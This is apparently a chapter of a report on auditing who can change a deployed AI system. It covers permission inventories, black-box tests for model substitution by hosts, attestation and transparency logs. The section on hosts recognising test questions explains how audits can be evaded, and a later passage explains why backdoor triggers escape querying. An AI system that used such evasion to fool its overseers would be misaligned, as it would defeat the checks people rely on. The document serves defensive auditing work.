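The search works because the hospital's graph is small and its rules are simple. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can handle every case. They described a computer system by a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell lists rights, such as reading or owning a file. A command checks for certain rights in the table and, if they are there, adds or deletes rights, rows or columns. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it.

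Their proof shows that such a table can simulate any computer program. Each user stands for one cell of the program's memory, the user's rights over itself record what the cell contains, and the commands carry out the program's steps. A particular right then leaks exactly when the program reaches its final state. No general method can predict whether an arbitrary program will ever reach that state, so none can answer the safety question. Even for some single, fixed systems, no algorithm can answer the question for every starting table.

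An auditor may still be able to check a particular system. Harrison and colleagues compared the problem to programming languages, where no method can detect every ambiguous grammar but people can still prove that a given language is unambiguous. They also found two restricted kinds of system for which an algorithm can always answer the question. In one, every command performs a single operation, which they admitted was unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected an error in a proof about how hard this case is. In the other, no command can create new users or files, but in the worst case the calculation could take far too long to be useful.

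More practical restrictions are possible. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in the same year that an algorithm can check in time proportional to the system's size. The hospital search is also fast because it treats any account a person could create as already theirs and never takes away a right that somebody has gained. It may therefore list someone who could never use two rights together because they would have to give up one to get the other. An auditor can remove a false entry after an hour's work, but a holder missing from the list could do much more harm.

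The theorem still matters when an organisation designs its permissions. If staff can write scripts that create accounts and grant them rights, and those accounts can run further scripts, the system gets closer to the kind that nobody can fully check. A hospital can avoid this by keeping a fixed list of roles and allowing only a few named people to change it.

Harrison and colleagues also noticed that the safety question is trivial if the table includes people who can give a right away, so they suggested deleting the trusted people first. This is a sensible way for a hospital about to hire a contractor to test whether the contractor could reach the prompt without a trusted person's help. But a control inventory has to keep the trusted people in, because their power is a large part of what it is meant to record.

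### Checking the list

An inventory can be wrong because it lists powers that people no longer have or because it leaves people out.

To check for the first error, an auditor can pick entries at random and ask each holder to make a harmless change to a test copy of the system. If a share $p$ of the entries is wrong, the chance that $n$ random entries are all correct is about $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 5% and $n$ at 59, this is just under 5%, so an auditor who finds no mistakes in 59 entries can be about 95% confident that fewer than one entry in 20 is wrong. Every holder who can act alone and reach every user is worth testing.

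The entry for who would notice a change is probably the easiest to get wrong, because people tend to assume that a colleague reads the logs. With management's permission, an auditor can check this entry by making a small unannounced change and seeing who reports it.

Missing holders are a harder problem, because an auditor can't sample people who aren't on the inventory. The auditor can instead compare the inventory with records kept for other purposes. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends a similar check for models in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). The auditor should obtain a complete inventory of the models that a company developed or modified, and compare it with training logs, code repositories and deployment records before choosing a sample. For a list of holders, the useful records might be supplier invoices, old employment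 contracts, and logs of every outside address that a server contacts.

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have failed to see, and an auditor can borrow it. Two teams compile inventories without talking to each other. If the first team finds $n_1$ holders, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1\, n_2}{m}$$

If one team finds 40 holders, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 24, or 50. Together the teams have found 46, so about four are probably missing. But the method assumes that every holder is equally easy to find, which is untrue here. Both teams will find the prompt editors, but both may overlook a forgotten access key, so the number missing is likely to be higher than four.

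### What existing standards record

Many organisations already have a software bill of materials, which resembles a control inventory. It is a machine-readable list of a product's components, usually with each component's name, version, supplier and dependencies. An AI bill of materials adds such things as models, adapters and datasets. When the altered versions of LiteLLM appeared in March 2026, an organisation with a current list could have checked within minutes whether it was running one of them.

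A software bill of materials lists a system's components, but not everyone who holds the power to change the system. A typical one would have listed LiteLLM but not Trivy, the security scanner through which the attackers probably got in, because Trivy checked the product without being part of it. It would have listed XZ Utils and its version number but not Jia Tan. A project can also give a new volunteer the right to publish releases without changing any files, so the number of holders goes up while the bill of materials stays the same.

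OWASP, a non-profit community that writes security guidance for programmers, publishes the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, written so that an auditor can test each one. An organisation that follows the chapter on access control should end up with records of many of its own people who can change the system directly. OWASP describes the standard as a set of technical controls and leaves governance to other frameworks, so an auditor will need other sources to list the owners and governments that could change the system.

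The chapter *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* contained four controls for hosted models in April 2026. The customer lists each hosted model with its provider, address and version, and any other model that might take over its requests. A change of model, version or routing triggers new security tests before the customer continues using the model in high-risk work. Logs record the exact model identifier the provider returned, or that it returned none. In the most sensitive systems, if the provider doesn't reveal enough to identify the model, the software stops or somebody must explicitly approve the model's use.

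These controls would have helped customers of the gateways that swapped models, at least where the identifier was accurate. The same chapter requires a permanent record of who made each change to a model. Like any log of changes, this record leaves out anyone who has the power to change the model but has never used it.

US federal buyers rely partly on contracts. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued M-25-22, a memorandum telling agencies that buy AI to require vendors by contract to give notice before adding new AI features or components. A December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, lists documents that agencies should obtain when they buy language models, such as an acceptable use policy and a model card (a summary of what a model is for and how it performed in tests). FINOS, a foundation that supports open-source software in finance, has similar advice for banks.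 Its *Version (pinning) of the foundational model* recommends contracts that require suppliers to number their versions, publish release notes and warn users before retiring a model.

| Instrument | What it records | What an auditor still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Software or AI bill of materials | Components, versions and suppliers | Who can publish the next version, and which outside tools can affect it |
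| OWASP's hosted-model controls | Provider, address, version and fallback models | Who inside the provider can change the model, and who can give the provider orders |
| Cloud Security Alliance's inventory check | Models the company developed or modified | People who could modify a model and haven't |
| Federal procurement memoranda | Changes the vendor is about to make, and documents about the model | Powers the vendor isn't using, and parties with no contract with the agency |

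A duty to announce changes is still worth having because it can make an unannounced change a breach of contract, which gives the vendor a reason not to change the system without notice.

### Thirteen providers without a chain of custody

The first step of the procedure, fixing the served configuration, is often impossible with public information. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, published at ICML 2026, reviewed the public documents of 13 providers (seven model developers and six hosts) for a chain of custody, meaning a documented link between the model tested for safety and the one that answers customers. A full chain required a versioned name for the tested model, a version identifier visible to customers during use, and a clear account of which changes lead to new tests or limit the earlier claims. None of the 13 providers met all three requirements.

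Abraham and Bucknall reached the same conclusion about the nine developers in their sample. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives scores for models it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but customers request dated versions, such as the one from 7 August 2025, and the report doesn't specify which dated version produced the scores. Anthropic came closest to fully linking its test results to the version customers use, because it names a fixed version that customers can request and says it tested that one. But some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

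Hosts can add further differences. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Together AI states the numerical precision at which it runs each open model, but the other six hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, including Groq, don't.

Seven of the nine developers publish numerical results from safety testing, so these gaps don't mean that they neglect it. Because both reviews relied mainly on what outsiders can see, a large customer might get more information under a private contract. Anyone else has to leave a gap in the first line of an inventory of a hosted system.

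### How reviewers list the holders of blockchain upgrade keys

Public lists of the people who can change a system already exist for some software that handles money. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep. Its code can't normally change after release, but many contracts forward their work to a second program, whose address they store. Anyone who can replace that address can change the contract's rules, and could use this power to take users' money.

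L2BEAT, a research group, reviews networks that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Its page for each network lists the accounts that can upgrade the contracts, how many people must sign, and how long an upgrade must wait before taking effect. Arbitrum, one of the largest of these networks, has a 12-member security council, and any nine members acting together can install an emergency upgrade immediately. Ordinary upgrades need a vote and then a waiting period.

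The waiting period lets users leave if they dislike an upgrade. If an upgrade takes effect after a delay $D$ and a user needs time $T$ to withdraw their money, the exit window is

$$W = D - T$$

If an upgrade is delayed by ten days and a withdrawal takes seven, users have three days to notice the upgrade and decide whether to leave. If withdrawals take longer than the delay, users can't get out before the upgrade takes effect. L2BEAT grades networks partly on the length of this exit window. Its middle grade has required at least seven days for upgrades by anyone less broadly based than a security council, and its highest grade has required 30 days.

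These reviews are possible because the permissions are public and the blockchain enforces them. A reviewer can read the number of signatures and the delay from the contract without trusting the company's description. The permissions for an AI system are stored in private databases at several companies, so a reviewer would need those companies' cooperation.

Even public permissions don't reveal who controls the accounts. In March 2022 hackers stole more than $600 million from Ronin, a network built for the game Axie Infinity. Moving money required five of nine signing keys, and Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, controlled four. In November 2021 a fifth signer had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf as a temporary measure, and nobody withdrew the permission afterwards, so the thieves needed to break into only one company.

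In February 2025 the exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in a theft that an auditor could not have predicted from a list of signers. Several staff members had to approve each transfer from a wallet through a website run by another company, Safe. Hackers altered the website so that it showed a routine transfer while the staff were actually approving new code for the wallet. The signers kept their keys throughout. An inventory would have needed to record that the signers relied on Safe's website, because whoever controlled it could decide what they believed they were approving. Whoever controlled the screen on which two hospital editors approve a change to a prompt would have the same power.

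AI hosts could adopt the delay without using a blockchain. A host might promise to announce each new model version 30 days before it replaces the old one. An auditor could then work out each customer's exit window by subtracting the time the customer needs to switch models. A company that uses a model to draft emails might switch in a day, which leaves it 29 days. A hospital that needs 60 days to test a replacement would have no exit window, and should ask for a longer delay or keep a second model ready.

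The 30-day promise needs an exception for urgent repairs, as a delay on installing updates does, and the auditor should look most closely at who can use that exception. If one manager can declare an emergency, that manager can change the model immediately, and the promise restrains only people without that authority.

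## What can be learned by querying the system from outside?

A host that promises 30 days' notice before replacing a model could break the promise without telling anyone. Its customers can try to catch it by sending questions and checking whether the answers still look the same. Anyone with an account can do this without the host's cooperation. Such tests have become cheap to run and fairly good at detecting a change that has already happened, but they can't find a power that nobody is using.

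### The basic test

An auditor first needs a trusted reference, a system known to run the right model. If the developer publishes the weights, the auditor can run the model on a private machine. For a closed model, the auditor can use the developer's official service as the reference for checking a gateway. A customer who doubts the official service can only compare its current answers with its earlier ones. That can reveal a change but can't show that the service was running the right model to begin with.

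Models choose their words partly at random, so two different answers prove nothing. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, put the question in terms of distributions. The live system passes if, for every prompt $x$,

$$P_{\text{live}}(\cdot \mid x) = P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

Suppose an auditor asks the reference system and the live system 100 times each to pick a number from 1 to 10. The reference system picks 7 60 times, and the live system picks it 42 times. To see whether luck could explain the gap, the auditor shuffles all 200 answers, deals them into two piles of 100, counts the 7s in each pile, and repeats this thousands of times. The counts differ by 18 or more in fewer than 2% of the shuffles, so the two systems probably have different distributions of answers.

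The false alarm rate is how often a test flags a system that hasn't changed, and power is how often it flags one that has. (This statistical sense of "power" is unrelated to a holder's power.) An auditor usually fixes the false alarm rate, often at 5%, and then tries to maximize power for a given number of queries. Neither figure is the chance that a flagged system has changed. If 10 of 100 gateways swap models, a test with 70% power and a 5% false alarm rate will flag about seven of those ten and four or five of the other 90.

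The simplest tests cost almost nothing. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used five questions, each sent 50 times, that ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. They report high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models. Once they had stored the reference answers, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents for the four models they priced.

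### OpenAI's system fingerprints

Some providers send information about the serving configuration with each answer. OpenAI's older programming interface returns a short code called the system fingerprint, which OpenAI's guide *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other options. The code changes if the customer changes the request settings. It also changes if OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its machines, which the guide says "may happen a few times a year".

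Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026, or 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt with the same settings from one account throughout, so any variation came from OpenAI's side.

| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
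| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

A dated model name doesn't identify one fixed serving configuration. Even the steadiest name was served by 37 configurations in two months, and each produced less than a fifth of the answers.

This doesn't show that OpenAI changed the weights. The same weights can run on many groups of machines and versions of the serving software, and each combination could have its own code. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what goes into the code, so an outsider can't tell which part of a configuration changed. The codes aren't random, though. The general name gpt-4o shared 121 of them with the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's statement that the general name points to that version. The May and November 2024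 versions shared none with any other name.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored one of these dated versions, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, between June and December 2025 and detected no change in its behaviour. However, they had set their alarm to ignore small shifts, and their monitoring ended before the fingerprint study began, so the weights could have changed slightly during the monitoring or at any time after it.

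Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that OpenAI's fingerprint code can't tie a safety claim to a particular system. A new code was a useful prompt to rerun the tests, but OpenAI has deprecated the fingerprint and left it out of its newer interface. A gateway could also return any code its operator chose.

### Three tests for a substitute model

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for hosts that send some of their requests to a cheaper model. It works for models with published weights. The auditor runs a private copy of the claimed model and uses it to measure how surprising each answer from the host is. If the copy gives a token probability $q$, the token's surprise is $-\ln q$, which is large for unlikely tokens. The score for a whole answer is

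$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise of token $t$, $H_t$ is the average surprise the copy predicts at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of that surprise. Answers from the claimed model mostly score near 0. Another model will sometimes produce words that the claimed model hardly ever would, and those answers score much higher. The auditor counts the answers that score above 3 and flags the host if there are too many.

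*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* presents IRIS, a test that doesn't require access to the model's weights. When a language model generates a "random" string of digits, the string contains patterns, such as favouring certain digits or switching too often between them, and software can learn to recognise the model by these patterns. The auditor can also estimate what fraction of requests went to a substitute model and, if the substitute is in the auditor's library of known models, name it.

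Agents often return only a tool request, with no text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares which tool a model picks when several would do the job equally well, such as three calendar programs. Models acquire stable preferences among such tools in training.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Changes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-TAIL | The weights and 200 requests | With 10% of requests going to a substitute, at least 69% of tests in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% for any of 26 honest services |
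| IRIS | Sample answers from known models and 80 requests | With 30% going to a substitute, 85% of tests on average | 1.7% |
| AgentProv | A trusted reference and 1,000 requests | With every request going to a substitute, all 630 pairs of models | None when comparing 36 models with themselves |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different models and different shares of substitution. The IRIS figure covers only 218 of 272 pairs of commercial models. The models in the other 54 pairs were too hard to tell apart, often because they were closely related.

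API-TAIL also has difficulty detecting substitutions between closely related models. Mei and colleagues replaced some of Qwen3.8-27B's answers with answers from the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B. When the older model's answers were long and came from its developer's own platform, the test caught at most 7% of cases, even with a quarter of the answers replaced and 400 requests. Wang and colleagues found that their test missed a smaller OpenAI model once the genuine model answered half the requests, and missed the substitute in another pair once the genuine model answered 40%. Such tests will probably catch a host that replaces every answer with one from a very different model, but may well miss a host that mixes in answers from an earlier version.

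### Honest differences that set off the alarm

Two honest hosts running the same weights can give different answers. They may compress the weights differently, use different randomness settings, discourage repeated words to different degrees, or add a default system prompt. When the IRIS researchers compared hosts of the same open model, they could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs, and they attribute the differences to compression and low-level software. A difference between hosts is therefore not enough to show fraud.

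API-TAIL deals with this in two steps. The auditor first finds the randomness setting that best fits the whole batch of answers, since an honest host's settings tend to shift all the answers together, while a substitute produces a few odd ones. The auditor then generates answers from the private copy under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and chooses a threshold that keeps false alarms to about 5% under each. The list has to cover the configurations a host might realistically use. When Mei and colleagues removed the five that discourage repetition, the test flagged the developer's own service in 27% of short-answer audits.

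System prompts are a common cause of false alarms. Wang and colleagues kept the weights of five small models fixed and gave each model three different system prompts, one of which was a single space. Two older tests, which compare text, wrongly reported a different model in 10 and 8 of the 15 cases, while the tool test did so once.

Whether such an alarm counts as an error depends on what the auditor wants to know. Someone checking which model a gateway resells would like to ignore the system prompt, but an auditor of latent control wants to find hidden instructions. API-TAIL flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. For an auditor of latent control, those alarms are correct. The tool test would probably have missed many such prompts, because system prompts have little effect on its results. If an auditor runs both kinds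 of test and finds that the text has changed but the choice of tools hasn't, new instructions or settings are a more likely cause than a new model.

Earlier turns in a conversation can also cause false alarms. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, collected reference answers in fresh conversations, then asked the same models for random numbers after several turns of chat. Five of the nine unchanged models set off the alarm in more than 15% of long conversations. One of the five, Gemma-3-27B, did so every time, and the digit it gave most often had shifted from 3 to 7.

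Tian avoids this by also sending the whole conversation so far to the official service four times per turn, then ranking the gateway's reply among the four official ones by how typical it looks. Over four turns, this wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and caught 81% of sessions with a substitute. It cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet. The official replies also have to be recent. In an earlier run that used replies two to four days old, the test wrongly flagged 3 of 24 honest sessions.

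### When the host recognises the test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. An AI host could similarly recognise an auditor's questions and send them to a different model, since it reads every question before deciding which model answers.

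Many test questions are easy to spot, because few customers ask for a random digit 50 times. Tian trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of common test questions and mistook only 1% of ordinary requests for tests. Suppose a gateway sends 30% of its traffic to a cheap model, but uses such a classifier to send every recognised test to the genuine model. The classifier misses 2% of test questions, and 30% of those go to the cheap model, so about 0.6% of all test questions reach it. An audit of 80 questions then has a 62% chance of never reaching the cheap model.

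A gateway can also start a conversation with the genuine model and switch to the cheap one later, when each request costs more because it includes everything said so far. In Tian's data, switching after four of eight turns cut the bill by 52% to 61%. The cheap model then imitated the style of the earlier answers. When DeepSeek replaced Claude Sonnet mid-conversation, a text classifier's detection rate fell from 97% to 72%.

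Auditors can make such evasion harder by using questions that look like ordinary work, as Zhu and colleagues recommend, and by sending them through a real customer's account. A host could alter the answers for just one hospital, and tests from an auditor's own account would not detect this. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some test questions so that others can repeat the check, and keeping a second set private and changing it regularly. A host that has prepared for the public questions would pass those but might fail the private ones. Wang and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a small model to copy a larger one's choice of tools. The small model passed on the 48 situations it was trained on but failed on 12 new ones.

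Private questions stop being private once the auditor sends them, because the host then has a copy. Ristea and Mavroudis accept that no set of questions can prove a model's identity to an auditor if the host knows the questions and has tuned its answers to match. Any such proof has to come from inside the host's machines, for example through attestation.

### Why more queries cannot find an unused power

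Even if no host ever cheated on a test, there would be a limit to what queries can find. Suppose someone has altered the system's response to a fraction $p$ of requests, and an auditor sends $n$ random ones. Each request has probability $1-p$ of missing the altered part, so all $n$ miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one request hits it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one request in a thousand is altered, 1,000 queries have about a 63% chance ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$) of including at least one that is altered. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 queries.

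That is the chance of receiving an altered answer, but the auditor also has to notice it. If an altered answer stands out with probability $q$, the chance of noticing at least one falls to $1-(1-pq)^n$, a formula that the IRIS researchers use to decide how many queries to send. With $q$ at 20%, an auditor sending the same 1,000 queries would notice an altered answer only 18% of the time. Honest answers can also look odd. If a single odd answer raises the alarm, fewer than about one honest answer in 20,000 can look odd if the false alarm rate over 1,000 queries is to stay below 5%. The choice of questions also affects $p$. An instruction to favour one pension fund might not change the random numbers a model generates, so the auditor has to ask about pensions.

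For an unused power, $p$ is zero, so the formula gives $1-1^n = 0$ for every $n$, however well the auditor chooses the questions. A clean result also doesn't rule out later use, because the holder may act as soon as the test is over.

A lucky query could set off a trained-in trigger, but the odds can be hopeless. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of four words from a list of 1,024, which allows $1024^4 = 2^{40}$ equally likely phrases, or about 1.1 trillion. An auditor who tries a million different phrases finds the trigger with probability

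$$\frac{10^6}{2^{40}} \approx 9 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about one in a million. For an even chance, the auditor would have to try half of the phrases, which would take 17 years at 1,000 a second. Some triggers are much easier to guess, such as a year or a company's name, so trying a few thousand likely ones is still worthwhile. But if none of them works, the auditor has learned very little about a trigger whose author chose it at random.

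### What the tests are good for

Query tests are most useful for detecting a power while someone is using it. For a few cents, a customer of a cheap gateway can find out whether it is probably selling the model it claims to sell. A failed test doesn't identify the cause or the person responsible, so the customer's next step is to ask the gateway for an explanation and check it against other evidence, such as the number of tokens billed.

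Regular queries can also show when a model changed. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months. They requested one token in reply, along with the model's log probabilities for the most likely tokens, which carry far more information than the token itself. In laboratory trials on small models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, it would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for an established test that compares longer answers.

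Hourly testing needs a strict threshold, since a 5% false alarm rate would produce more than one false alarm a day for every service. Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's results with the next day's and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, and none in OpenAI's 19 services. They couldn't tell whether a change came from new weights or new serving software. They asked four providers about some of the earlier changes. Two didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

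Only 23% of the reachable services on the gateway OpenRouter return these probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the answers. It searches for prompts to which the model has two almost equally likely first tokens. If the model's internal scores for the two tokens are $a$ and $b$, the odds of the first against the second are

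$$e^{(a-b)/T}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Suppose the scores are tied, and an update raises $a$ by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability goes from 50% to 50.5%, which is practically invisible. At 0.01 it jumps to 88%, and a handful of queries will show the difference. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best test that uses only answers.

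Knowing when a model's answers changed helps an auditor use the control inventory. If they changed between Tuesday and Wednesday, the auditor can check who logged in, which updates arrived and which holders could have acted that quickly. This may narrow dozens of possible holders down to a few.

The same monitoring can check a holder's promises. If a host promises to keep a model version fixed until June and the model's answers change in March, the customer has good reason to ask why, although the cause may be harmless, such as new hardware. If the answers don't change, the host has probably kept its promise so far, but it may still be able to break it. The customer should collect reference answers on the day it approves the system, using its own questions and its own account, because the original model may not be available for comparison after the host replaces it.

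## Can cryptographic proof show that no one can change the system unnoticed?

Query tests are the best a customer can do when a host won't cooperate. A cooperative host can offer attestation, in which the server's hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded. If customers can compare that statement with a public record of approved software, most changes to the system will leave a trace that outsiders can find. But the company that approves new software keeps its power to change the system, and the chip's maker gains some, because customers have to trust the keys inside the chip.

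### How a server identifies its software

Attestation for AI usually relies on protected hardware, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a processor, often paired with a GPU, that encrypts a program's memory and isolates it, so that even the server's administrator shouldn't be able to read or alter it. A typical exchange goes as follows:

1. As the protected system starts, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software before running it, and combines the hashes into a measurement.
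2. The customer's software sends the server a fresh random number.
3. The hardware signs the measurement, the random number and a public encryption key. It does this with a secret key that the chip's maker has certified.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved ones.
5. If the measurement is on the list, the customer's software encrypts the question with the public key and sends it.

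The random number prevents the host from reusing an old statement. Including the encryption key is just as important, as Mortensen (2025) explains in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. If the key were left out, a host could show the customer an honest server's attestation and have the question encrypted for a different machine.

One common way to combine the hashes is

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i))$$

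where $c_i$ is the $i$-th piece of software, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two values end to end. The measurement $m_i$ depends on every piece so far and on their order. A hostile program can't erase its own entry, because the hardware recorded it before the program started. To hide the entry afterwards, the program would have to find an input that brings the measurement back to an approved value, which is infeasible with a good hash function.

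### What this shows about the weights and the prompt

A serving program can contain the hash of one approved weights file and load only a file that matches it. A customer who recognises that program's measurement then knows which weights it uses. But if the program loads whatever file the host puts in a folder, the measurement could be the same for any model. The loading software also has to be secure. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) mentions an attack, by the security company's own researchers, that swaps a model's weights as it loads.

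Likewise, changing the system prompt changes the measurement only if the prompt is part of the measured software. An operator who sends the prompt with each request, or keeps it in a setting outside the measurement, can change it without affecting the attestation. Retrieved documents and tool descriptions also usually arrive after the measurement, so the attestation doesn't cover them. An auditor therefore needs to list everything that can enter the model's input from outside the measured software, and who controls it.

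Attestation also can't show that a model has no backdoor trained into it, because triggering a backdoor doesn't change the model's hash. A hospital can confirm that it is still running the model it approved, but not that the model was free of backdoors when it was approved.

### Signed models and public logs

Customers need a way to decide which measurements and files to approve. A model's publisher can help by hashing every file in the model's folder and signing the list of hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this in April 2025. Checking a signature on the whole folder would reveal an altered chat template as well as altered weights. But the signature shows only who signed the files, and a volunteer who compresses a developer's model can sign the compressed copy.

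A signature also doesn't prevent a publisher from signing a special version for one customer. Transparency logs are meant to expose this. They are public lists of releases whose operators can add entries but can't change or delete old ones unnoticed. Similar logs have recorded website certificates for more than a decade.

Most logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree. The log's software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair and continues until one hash, the root, is left:

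$$\text{parent} = H(\text{left} \,\|\, \text{right})$$

Changing any old entry changes the root, so anyone who kept an earlier root can detect the change. Proving that an entry is in a log of $n$ entries takes about $\log_2 n$ hashes, or 20 for a million entries. The operator could still show one version of the log to a hospital and another to everyone else. To prevent this, independent witnesses can sign each root, and the hospital's software can reject roots they haven't signed.

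If the hospital's software accepts only logged releases, a host that wants to run a special version has to publish that version's hash. Somebody still has to examine the release because, as Mortensen points out, a log shows that someone has published a program, but not that the program is trustworthy.

### Why clean source code is not enough

When a build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the published source gets exactly the same file, which guards against an attack like the one on SolarWinds' build server. To make a build reproducible, programmers have to remove many small causes of variation, such as the time of the build or the order in which the computer reads the files.

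Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a backdoor could be hidden using a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program. His compromised compiler added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Whenever it compiled a new version of the compiler, it inserted the code that made both of these changes. Thompson could then delete that code from the compiler's source, and it would survive in every later version. Reviewers would find nothing wrong with the source of either program. A reproducible build wouldn't help if everyone used the same compromised compiler, since they would all get the same altered file.

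David Wheeler developed a check, which he called diverse double-compiling and set out most fully in a 2009 dissertation. It uses a second compiler from an unrelated source. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its source code and $T$ the second compiler, and let $A(s)$ be the program that $A$ produces from $s$. The tester computes

$$X = T(s), \qquad Y = X(s)$$

and checks whether $Y = A(s)$. The files $X$ and $A$ will normally differ, because two compilers translate the same source in different ways. But if both are honest translations of $s$, they do the same job, so they should produce identical files when they compile $s$. If $A$ contains Thompson's trick, $A(s)$ will contain it too, while $Y$ won't, unless $T$ has the same trick. Wheeler used the method successfully on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, and it exposed a deliberately corrupted compiler for the language Lisp.

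No similar check is practical for the weights of a large model. A developer could publish all its training code and data, but repeating the training could cost millions of dollars, and tiny rounding differences would usually produce different weights. Even a perfect repetition wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because any poisoned examples in the training data would give the second model the same backdoor as the first.

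### Several keys and a waiting period

One stolen signing key can be enough to approve hostile software, as the leaked firmware keys showed. Requiring several keys makes this much less likely. If each of $n$ keys has a probability $p$ of theft in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least the $k$ keys needed is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

If each of five keys has a 5% chance of being stolen, and the thefts are independent, the chance that an attacker gets enough keys to approve a change is about 23% when one key is enough and 0.12% when three are required. Requiring three keys helps less if all five keyholders work in the same office or use the same signing software, because one break-in could then expose several keys.

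Customers benefit most if their own software enforces the rule. A hospital's software could refuse to send a question unless three keyholders had signed the server's software and its hash had been in the public log for 14 days. The host then could not move the hospital to a new version without two weeks' notice. *Is private inference real yet?*, a set of ratings from May 2026, describes a similar check in a program called Hermes. When a provider's measurements change, Hermes stops working until someone has reviewed and accepted the new ones. But whoever can update the hospital's software can also remove the rule, so updates to that software need the same protection.

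### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for the AI model on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple designed it mainly to keep users' data private, but it also limits who can change the software that produces the answers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that run only code signed by Apple and can't load additional code while running. The same protection covers the model's files. Administrators can't log in remotely, even during an outage.

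The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in a public log can read it. Apple promised to publish every release for inspection within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a software update came out first. A new version can therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders can examine it, although they can see its hash from the start.

Apple also tries to prevent anyone from singling out a user. An outside company relays each request and hides the device's internet address, and an anonymous credential shows that the device may use the service. The part of the system that suggests servers receives nothing that identifies the user, so an attacker who controlled a few servers would struggle to direct a particular hospital's questions to them. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* notes that if the relay companies, Cloudflare and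 Fastly, colluded with Apple, they could identify a user and send that user's request to a compromised server.

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), independent researchers Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it uses the published protocol. However, outsiders can't reproduce Apple's builds, and Apple has released only part of the source code. When the researchers overwrote a credential's signature with zeros, Apple's servers still accepted the credential, even though the published source contains a check that should have rejected it. The flaw didn't let outsiders in, because each request also needed a second credential, but it shows that an auditor can't tell from source code alone which checks are active on the live servers.

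Some settings can also change while a server is running. A contents list of Apple's security guide, captured by ConductAtlas, includes a chapter on settings Apple can adjust at runtime and files it distributes to running servers. An auditor would need to know which of these settings and files can affect an answer.

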